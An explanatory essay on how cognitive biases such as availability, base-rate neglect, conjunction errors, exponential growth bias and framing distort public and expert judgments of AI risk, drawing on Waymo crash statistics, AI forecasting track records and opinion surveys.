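The classic evidence for the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, is a study in which students estimated deaths from 41 causes. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Gigerenzer pointed out that random error may explain part of the pattern. But it doesn't easily explain why, in a follow-up, the errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with selective reporting in two newspapers. The coverage may not have caused the errors, though, because newspapers may also print more about what their readers already fear.

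Driverless cars are a useful test case because they have produced both memorable incidents and a long statistical record. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. A driver's video of the second incident spread widely. Waymo says that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt on Highway 101.

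Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 840 fewer injury crashes over that distance. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower, with about 3 crashes instead of 58. A person who relies on memory will count the incident on Highway 280 but not the crashes that were avoided, because nobody could see or film them.

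| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The video from Highway 280 | This kind of failure can happen | How often it happens |
| Repeated entries into construction zones | Earlier fixes did not work | How many people such failures will injure |
| Waymo's crash rates | Injury crashes per mile on ordinary streets | Freeways, deaths, and failures too rare to have happened yet |

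Because Waymo chose the method, it matters how much the result depends on it. The company raised the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about three quarters. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), covered about 50 million earlier miles. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes overall, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison is more useful to a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis than to a sober, rested driver deciding whether to take one.

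These averages don't conflict with the ban, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company has driven too few miles to compare. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles also had more evidence than a popular video. Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones after the company tried to correct the problem, and Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in the state once in 2026. The ban is therefore poor evidence of availability bias. Concluding from the video that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers on city streets would be an example of that bias, but it would also be a mistake to defend the freeway service with the 82% figure, a base rate that doesn't include freeways.

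A good average is also weak evidence about failures too rare to have shown up in it. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. The arithmetic is the same as for an assistant that answers 20 questions correctly. Even a fleet with no fatal crash in 271 million miles could have a true rate of one fatal crash every 90 million miles, which is roughly the death rate on American roads as a whole.

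Cars that run the same software can also fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time. Waymo's cars, for example, stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco. A good record does not rule out a rare but very large failure. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment with a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, but half of its owners would see 34 gains in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty update had a 1% chance of causing 10,000 serious crashes over the same 271 million miles. The expected harm would be 100 serious crashes, more than the 55 that the cars avoided, yet there would be a 99% chance that the record looked as good as it does now. Engineers would have to look for such a fault in the software's design and testing, because it would not show up in the crash statistics until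 it caused crashes.

### Base rates and feelings

Base-rate neglect could make one bad crash outweigh millions of safe miles. In the experiment with engineers and lawyers, participants seemed to ignore the base rate entirely. Roy-Stang and Davies report that later reviews found people do give base rates some weight, though too little, and give them more if they trust the source. Discounting a company's figures about its own product can therefore be sensible, but it is harder to justify once an independent institute has found a reduction of similar size.

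Most of the larger risks of AI have no settled base rate that people could neglect. A forecaster could compare advanced AI with earlier technologies, few of which caused a global catastrophe, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which often went badly for other species. The forecast depends largely on which comparison the forecaster chooses, and psychology can't determine which one to use. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that people give too much weight to well-publicised AI failures or successes and too little to statistics, but they did not measure this effect.

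The affect heuristic, which means judging something by whether it seems good or bad overall, can distort estimates of both risks and benefits. Finucane and colleagues (2000), whose work Yudkowsky describes, gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the risks were higher also thought the benefits were smaller, and time pressure strengthened the effect. Because each group received information about only one of the two, a real connection between risk and benefit can't explain the result.

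Yudkowsky admits to having once made this mistake about AI, expecting larger benefits from it than from any other technology and feeling no anxiety about it. After studying it in more detail, he realised that a technology powerful enough to bring those benefits would also be harder to control. This is one person's recollection, but an experiment like Finucane's would be easy to run on AI. Participants could read about a medical discovery made with AI, then estimate the chance that AI will help someone build a weapon. If reading about the discovery lowered their estimates, their good feelings about it would be the likely reason.

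The affect heuristic may also influence how people react to safety figures. In an experiment by Slovic and colleagues (2002), average support for an airport safety measure was 10.4 out of 20 when it would save 150 lives, and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives. People can't easily tell whether 150 is a lot, but they can see that 98% is close to the maximum. For the same reason, "95% fewer serious crashes" may impress people more than "55 fewer serious crashes", though both describe Waymo's record.

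### Detailed stories and many routes

Harm from AI often requires several things to go wrong in turn, or could come about in several different ways. People are bad at combining the probabilities in both cases. Maya Bar-Hillel showed this in an experiment, described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, in which people bet on drawing marbles and put each marble back before drawing the next.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
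|---|---|
| One red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
| At least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red | 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% |

Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, which is the reverse of the right order. Tversky and Kahneman explained this by anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little for the number of draws. The mistake cost these players little because the odds were so close, but it grows with the number of draws. Over 20 draws, the chance of drawing red every time from the 90% bag is 12%, and the chance of drawing at least one red from the 10% bag is 88%.

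A story can make the first of these errors worse. Tversky and Kahneman told 88 students about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination. The students ranked statements about her by probability, and 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. But it fits the description better, and the students seem to have judged how well each statement fit rather than how probable it was.

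Some critics replied that the students had misunderstood the question, for instance by reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman reproduced the error in a bet that excludes this reading. They offered 125 students $25 if a chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR, and 65% chose the second. But the second sequence is the first with a green in front, so whenever it appears, the first appears too. The error becomes much less common when people have to say how many out of 100 people fit each description, much as counting cases helped the gynaecologists, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he concludes that the fallacy has survived every test meant to disprove it. People can follow the rule, but they are less likely to apply it when a description is vivid.

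Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a congress in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a significantly higher figure. The invasion gave a reason for the break and made the break easier to imagine.

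A detailed account of an AI disaster can gain credibility in the same way. Suppose a story has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the one before. The whole story has a 33% chance of coming true, though each step sounds likely. Reassurances have the same weakness. If an AI system is safe only as long as five independent safeguards all work, and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that at least one fails is 41%.

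People can also make the opposite error and overlook danger that is spread over many routes. If there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one is 26%, but a person who examines them one by one may dismiss them all. If the routes are not independent, the total could be as low as 3%, when they all happen in the same circumstances, or as high as 30%, when no two can happen together. Anyone who adds up a long list of dangers has to say which of these cases is closest to the truth.

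Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps can also make a real danger look negligible. If each of ten steps is given a probability of 80%, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. But if the early steps make the later ones more likely, so that each should be given 95%, the total is about 60%. A sceptic who splits the story into ever more steps and gives each a modest probability can make the total as low as they like. Under the conjunction rule, a detailed story is less likely than a vaguer version of it, but both can still be likely.

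### Growth that multiplies

Forecasts of AI also depend on how people extend a trend. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate something that grows by a constant factor, usually because one imagines it growing by a constant amount. The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria described it in 1975, after people shown a series of rapidly growing numbers badly underestimated how high it would go. Suppose the computing power available for AI grows 2.5-fold in a year. Someone with this bias might project later years by adding 1.5 times the original amount each year instead of multiplying by 2.5.

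| Years from now | Same increase each year | Same growth rate each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 98 |

The two forecasters agree about the first year, but their projections for the third year differ by a factor of nearly three. The first forecaster may feel cautious and still be far off. Arithmetic alone can't show which projection is right, because growth by a constant factor eventually reaches limits such as money, electricity or, on a test, the maximum score of 100%. A person who extends the curve past those limits makes the opposite mistake and predicts too much growth.

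In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked how forecasts of AI had turned out over 18 months. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

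| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
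| AI solves an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7% chance that AI would achieve the last of these by December 2027.

One of the two reasons Todd gives for the misses resembles exponential growth bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who starts at 2% and expects two more points at each step will predict 12% after five steps, whereas doubling each time gives 64%.

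The other reason is ordinary uncertainty. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two trends. Suppose the slow trend leads to a score of 20% and the fast one to 60%, and both seem equally likely. A forecast of 40% is then reasonable, but it will miss by 20 points whichever trend continues. The many misses are weaker evidence than they look, since one unexpected acceleration could have caused most of them.

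Two of Todd's five formal forecasts were much too slow, and the outcomes fell outside the ranges Todd had given. If those ranges were supposed to contain the truth 80% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about 26% of the time. The researchers' estimate of 2054 is harder to attribute to bad luck, because it was almost three decades off. But it was one question about one field, and most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

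Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, which a general tendency to underestimate growth can't explain. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI companies automating their own research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares Lifland and Kokotajlo's own scenario with events. They found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a programming test called SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey also expected too much progress on that test. Revenue, however, grew slightly faster than in the scenario.

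The misses therefore don't establish a bias on their own. The superforecasters may have done badly because they assumed that an unusual trend would return to normal, an assumption that usually serves them well. To find out how much of the error comes from misreading growth, researchers could give forecasters the same data, randomly assigning each person a chart with an ordinary scale or a logarithmic one, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. If forecasts from the ordinary scale were lower, the difference would have to come from how people read the chart, since both groups would have the same reasons to doubt the trend.

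### Harms larger than any in memory

People also struggle to take the size of a harm into account. In the classic demonstration of scope neglect, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird and base their answer on how the picture makes them feel. They may also have a fixed sum in mind for good causes, in which case their answers are a weaker measure of how much they value birds. The result is similar for human lives. When researchers raised the stated death rate from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, the amount people said they would pay to remove the risk rose only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

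If the same holds for AI, a fault that could kill a million people will not worry the public a thousand times as much as one that could kill a thousand. No experiment in Yudkowsky's essay tested this for AI. Correcting for scope neglect can also mislead, because multiplying by a large number multiplies any error in the probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Nobody can tell such small probabilities apart by intuition, so the result may depend on a made-up probability.

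Normalcy bias is the expectation that things will go on as they have, even when there are signs of disaster. Yudkowsky does not use the term but describes the pattern in people who live on flood plains, who refuse flood insurance even at heavily subsidised prices and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst possible. Dams and levees prevent the small floods, so people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The remaining floods then do so much more damage that the average yearly damage increases. AI developers who fix every minor fault quickly could create the same false sense of security, but this is an analogy, and fixing minor faults may also teach them how to prevent major ones.

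A long record without a disaster is evidence that the risk is low. A hundred years without a certain kind of disaster make it unlikely that the yearly risk is above 3%, provided conditions have stayed the same. This reasoning fails for human extinction. Everyone who can look back on the record belongs to a species that has survived, so the record would show no extinction even if the risk had been high and humanity had been very lucky.

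People are especially optimistic when they make plans. Buehler and colleagues asked psychology students when they would finish their theses, and when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. On average, their realistic forecast was 33 days and their worst case was 48, but they took 55. A company that schedules three months for safety tests may be making the same mistake, and it may also overestimate its ability to control the finished system. The planning research can't be applied directly to AI progress as a whole, because the students were predicting their own work and most of the forecasters Todd scored were predicting other people's. The company leaders, who were predicting their own work, were somewhat too optimistic.

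People are also far too sure of their estimates. When Alpert and Raiffa asked for ranges that were 98% certain to contain the right answer to a factual question, 42.6% of the answers fell outside the ranges. Yudkowsky once estimated a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018, and by 2008 regarded the estimate as "complete gibberish". Such a forecast is hard to check even now, because people disagree about what would have counted as AI.

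Hindsight bias makes an accident look more predictable than it was. In an experiment based on a real lawsuit, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Only 24% of those who knew just what the city had known thought so, compared with 57% of those who also knew that the flood had happened. Telling people to avoid hindsight bias barely changed the result, at 56%. The bias could also distort how people judge the warnings that preceded the strike on the school in Minab. To judge whether ignoring them was negligent, an investigator would need to know how many equally serious warnings the military received about targets that turned out to be correct. Hindsight bias also affects how people judge forecasts. For example, the trend Todd doubted in early 2025 looks obvious now.

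Films supply examples of AI risks that history lacks. Yudkowsky complains that journalists writing about AI mention the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries, and calls this mistake generalising from fictional evidence. The journalists know that the films are fiction, but treat them as something that happened once and might happen again. The explanation combines availability with anchoring. In the best-known anchoring experiment, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Their median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Yudkowsky infers that a whole film should have a stronger effect than a number, but cites no experiment that measured this. Roy-Stang and Davies likewise only predict that people who have just seen a film about killer robots will think AI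 more dangerous.

### Biases that push both ways

It is easy to find biases only in one's opponents. Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people worse at changing their minds, because it gives them new reasons to dismiss what they don't want to hear. Taber and Lodge found some evidence for this in experiments on gun control and affirmative action, where politically knowledgeable students were more prone than others to favour arguments for their own side.

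When Yudkowsky asks in his essay why more people don't act on the risk of extinction, nearly all the answers he suggests are biases that would make them underestimate it. *Bias in Evaluating AGI X-Risks*, a list adapted from an essay by Forrest Landry, stresses the billions of dollars and the scientific prestige at stake in judging the dangers of AI. These are good reasons to suspect people who play the dangers down, but people can also earn money and prestige by warning of them. Each of the biases could lead people to overestimate the risk as well as underestimate it.

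| Bias | How it could make AI seem too dangerous | How it could make AI seem too safe |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | One filmed failure stands for millions of uneventful uses | Nobody remembers a catastrophe that has never happened |
| Affect | Dislike of AI companies raises estimates of every risk | A useful chatbot makes unrelated dangers seem smaller |
| Base-rate neglect | A single crash outweighs a good record | A single success outweighs a poor record |
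| Errors about compound events | A detailed disaster story seems likelier than its parts allow | Many small risks never get added up, or a chain of safeguards seems stronger than it is |
| Exponential growth bias | People underestimate how fast defences and safety tools will improve | People underestimate how soon dangerous abilities will arrive |
| Scope neglect | A harm to a few people gets as much weight as a disaster | A disaster gets as little weight as a harm to a few people |
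| Normalcy bias | People used to frequent AI failures expect them to continue after a fix | People used to harmless failures expect no serious ones |
| Optimism | Developers promise powerful systems sooner than they can build them, and critics believe them | Developers expect to finish safety work on time |
| Hindsight | After an accident, every similar product looks reckless | After a false alarm, every warning looks foolish |
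| Fictional evidence | A robot war comes to mind more readily than its probability warrants | The heroes usually win, and dangers unlike those in films get ignored |

Some of these entries are more plausible than others. Normalcy bias and optimism, for example, seem more likely to hide danger than to exaggerate it. But anyone who cites a row in an argument still has to show that the bias affects the judgment in question, and by how much. Even then, a forecaster who fears AI because of a film may be right about it. Yudkowsky advises starting with an opponent's factual errors, because if there are none, the opponent's psychology hardly matters.

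Researchers can detect some of these biases without knowing how dangerous AI is, because some answers contradict each other. They could ask one randomly chosen group for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, and another for the chance that it does so by helping terrorists make a virus. If the second group's average were higher, the details would have inflated the estimate, as they did for the analysts who considered an invasion of Poland. A third group could estimate the chance of a catastrophe by each of ten routes. If its estimate for any one route were higher than the first group's estimate for all routes together, people would be underestimating the total risk. Optimists and pessimists would both have to accept that either result showed an error.

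## How biases shape public debate about AI

Most people learn about the risks of AI from news reports, politicians, companies and friends rather than working them out for themselves, so one person's mistake can spread to millions of others.

### How an error spreads

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable after meeting it several times. Familiar claims are easier to take in, and people seem to mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Roy-Stang and Davies cite evidence that this happens even with claims that contradict what people already know. They expect frequent headlines about extinction to make people believe in the danger, and frequent advertisements to make people believe that a product is safe, whatever the evidence, but they tested neither prediction. Repetition is a reason to trust a claim more if several people have checked it independently, but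 not if many posts copy the same article.

Roy-Stang and Davies use "availability cascade" as another name for this effect, but the term usually refers to a social process. News outlets report a striking incident, the reports make similar incidents easier to remember, people talk about them more, and the outlets respond with more reports. Even if every report is accurate, the public gets a distorted picture because a chatbot's many correct answers aren't newsworthy.

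Campaigners can use the availability heuristic on purpose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to AI. They recommend using the heuristic by telling stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be", but acknowledge that such stories can make people think a harm is more common than it is.

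People also adopt opinions because others hold them (the bandwagon effect). This can be sensible, since other people may know something, but a crowd's opinion may rest on much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time, and people announce their opinions one after another. If the first two agree, a third person whose own evidence points the other way should still join them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone who follows is in the same position, so a thousand people can agree based on the evidence of only two. A crowd that forms this way is wrong about 31% of the time. If the thousand people had decided independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

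Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember evidence that fits what you already believe. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to judge evidence by whether you like the conclusion. A programmer with nothing at stake may show confirmation bias by testing an AI tool only on cases where it should work. Someone with savings in an AI company also has a motive to find that the tool works.

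In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted its view, even though the researchers had swapped the two studies' methods for half the participants. Some extra scrutiny of a surprising result is reasonable if the earlier belief rests on good evidence, but it is harder to defend judging a method by whether its result is welcome.

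### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often object that warnings about human extinction from AI distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

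The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
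| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and is the best evidence for distraction, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. Based on that experiment's published figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Even people who had just read about catastrophe thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than to cause a catastrophe.

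The participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence that warnings about existential risk don't distract individuals from current harms, but leaves open whether they divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little sign of distraction in policy either, because attention to current harms has held steady or grown, though it might have grown faster without the warnings. The study of individuals is also limited because reading five headlines is a poor substitute for years of news coverage.

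### Framing

Framing means influencing a judgment by how one presents the facts. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem (1981), participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of participants. Other participants read that 400 people would die under that option, and only 22% chose it. The two descriptions are equivalent if exactly 200 people live, though some participants may have taken "200 saved" to mean at least 200.

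Most framing experiments on AI are less strict, because they vary the content of the text as well as its wording. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes a US survey in which people supported AI more after reading a text that presented it as social progress than after reading one that presented it as a Pandora's box. Pictures, including menacing AIs from films, had no effect on their own but changed the effect of the text.

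In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 US participants a text about how AI can save energy and others a text about how much energy it uses. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave an average rating of about 9. The favourable text raised ratings by 21 points, and the unfavourable text lowered them by 29. Attributing the text to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

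These shifts are larger than most in this field, but they aren't clearly a sign of bias, since someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity should think worse of its effect on the environment. The effects on less related judgments look more like bias. The favourable text was mainly about saving energy in buildings, yet it made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. The unfavourable text lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 11 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people put very different technologies into a single category called AI.

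Political speeches have smaller effects. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a fictitious politician's statement about AI, automation and the economy. The table shows the percentage-point differences between their answers and those of people who read no statement.

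| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The statements mostly influenced people who already disagreed with them. The optimistic one reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic one raised concern about jobs mainly among optimists. Motivated reasoning would produce the opposite pattern, so the result suggests that many people don't yet hold firm opinions about AI that they want to defend. But participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly to continue, so they read it more carefully than most people read political speeches. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

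The balanced statement described the future as uncertain and set out both possibilities, so its effects may also hint at how people react when experts disagree. It increased demand for government action but made people less willing to sign a petition. To test the effect of expert disagreement, researchers would have to give everyone the same arguments and vary only how many experts accept them.

### What people know, fear and want

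Surveys measure people's knowledge, fears and wishes about AI, which don't always match. Battiston and colleagues asked about all three. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports on 1,330 US citizens, and Anthropic (2026) reports on 51,993 Americans. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, and its figures below are medians.

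| Survey | What people know | What they fear | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues, three countries, late 2024 | 24% knew that language models work by prediction | 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs | 64% wanted politicians to intervene |
| Pew Research Center, 25 countries, spring 2025 | 34% had heard or read a lot about AI | 34% were more concerned than excited | |
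| Anthropic, United States, late 2025 | | 64% were worried about job losses | 71% wanted the government involved |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, United States, early 2026 | 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 42% expected a negative effect on the country | 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI |

People can have heard of AI without understanding how it works. When Battiston's participants chose between three descriptions of how language models work, only 24% were right, fewer than the 33% expected from guessing. One wrong description was that the models replicate how the human brain works. This mistake is understandable, since engineers took the idea of neural networks from the brain.

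Support for regulation is not a measure of fear either. Among Americans who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Fear and hope also go together. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of people put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% were counted as worried. That 64% includes people with only mild concerns, because the survey counted anyone who chose 2 or more on a five-point scale.

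Opinions also vary by country and over time. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely than average to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. In the United States, the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). Among those under 30, it rose from 31% to 55%, according to Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026).

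None of these figures can show on its own that people are biased, because many of the questions have no known right answer. Battiston and colleagues call their participants "overly pessimistic" about jobs, but the participants' forecast may turn out to be correct. Whether a government should regulate AI depends partly on values, so two people who agree on every fact can still give different answers.

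Even a clear difference between groups can have several explanations. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. Using AI may have corrected exaggerated fears, less fearful people may have started using it sooner, or daily users may have more secure jobs. A single survey can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that gave randomly chosen people access to AI could.

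### Party loyalty

People who know little about an issue can take their opinion from a party cue, a signal of what their party thinks. Americans had few such cues about AI in June 2025. At that time, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, 2025). By May 2026, 44% of Republicans had a more positive opinion of AI than a year earlier, compared with 35% of Democrats (Axios, 2026). Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may have reassured Republicans. It also notes that young voters lean left and worry about entry-level jobs, which could explain part of the gap without any party cue.

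Other surveys differ on how far the parties have separated. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted more regulation. The survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. The parties differed by 65 percentage points on AI regulation, the smallest gap for any issue, and by 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. But *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 US and Canadian adults in which Borwein and colleagues found that beliefs about AI's economic effects tend to follow political lines.

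*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than others to want AI companies to moderate what their systems produce. It attributes this to party cues, but the difference doesn't prove that people copied their party, because people also choose parties that share their values. Differences between parties may also reflect other traits, such as education. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI often at work, but *The Politics of AI* (2026) found that this gap was no longer statistically significant after accounting for education.

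To isolate the effect of a party cue, researchers would have to describe the same AI policy to everyone and vary which party supported it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) ran a related experiment that varied the political leaning people saw in an AI. Their 2,144 US participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in a three-round conversation.

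Participants without a warning moved 1.20 points away from their original belief on a scale from 0 to 4. Those with the strongest warning moved 0.86 points, or 28% less (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret as motivated reasoning.

That interpretation is plausible, but extra scrutiny is also a sensible response to being told that a source is biased. The warning had about the same effect whether or not the mistaken belief matched the position of the participant's own party, so participants were not simply defending party policy. They may have been resisting a source from the other side or checking its arguments more carefully. The warning left them further from the economists' view, but they still moved 0.86 points toward it, so most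 of the effect of ChatGPT's arguments remained.

### Accusing opponents of bias

People in debates about AI often attack a speaker's motives. When a company warns that AI is dangerous, critics may call the warning marketing, because it implies that the product is powerful. They may also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, for example by demanding safety tests that only large companies can afford. When a company says its product is safe, critics point out that it wants to sell the product. Individuals face similar charges. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses arguments about AI risk, records one speaker's claim that warnings of extinction come from men who fear that smarter machines will threaten their status.

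A speaker's motive can be a good reason to trust their testimony less. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then its developer warns that it is. If the developer is twice as likely to give that warning when the system is dangerous as when it isn't, your estimate should rise to 33%. If you then learn that the developer would have given the warning either way, your estimate should return to 20%. It should not fall below 20%, because an uninformative warning is not evidence of safety. A developer's motives therefore don't justify critics in concluding that there is no danger.

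The charge of self-interest is also weak when it fits whatever the speaker does. A critic who attributes a company's warnings to marketing and its reassurances to greed can explain every statement it makes, but the explanation doesn't help to decide which statements are true. A more useful test is whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Anthropic's survey found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used. That result is awkward for an AI company, so a wish to look good doesn't easily explain why Anthropic published it.

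Motives matter much less when other people can check the evidence. If a company publishes a test that anyone can repeat, the result is equally good evidence whoever paid for it. The company may still have left out unfavourable results, so its motive is a reason to ask for them. Motives matter most when a company cites tests that no outsider can see, because then its word is the only evidence.

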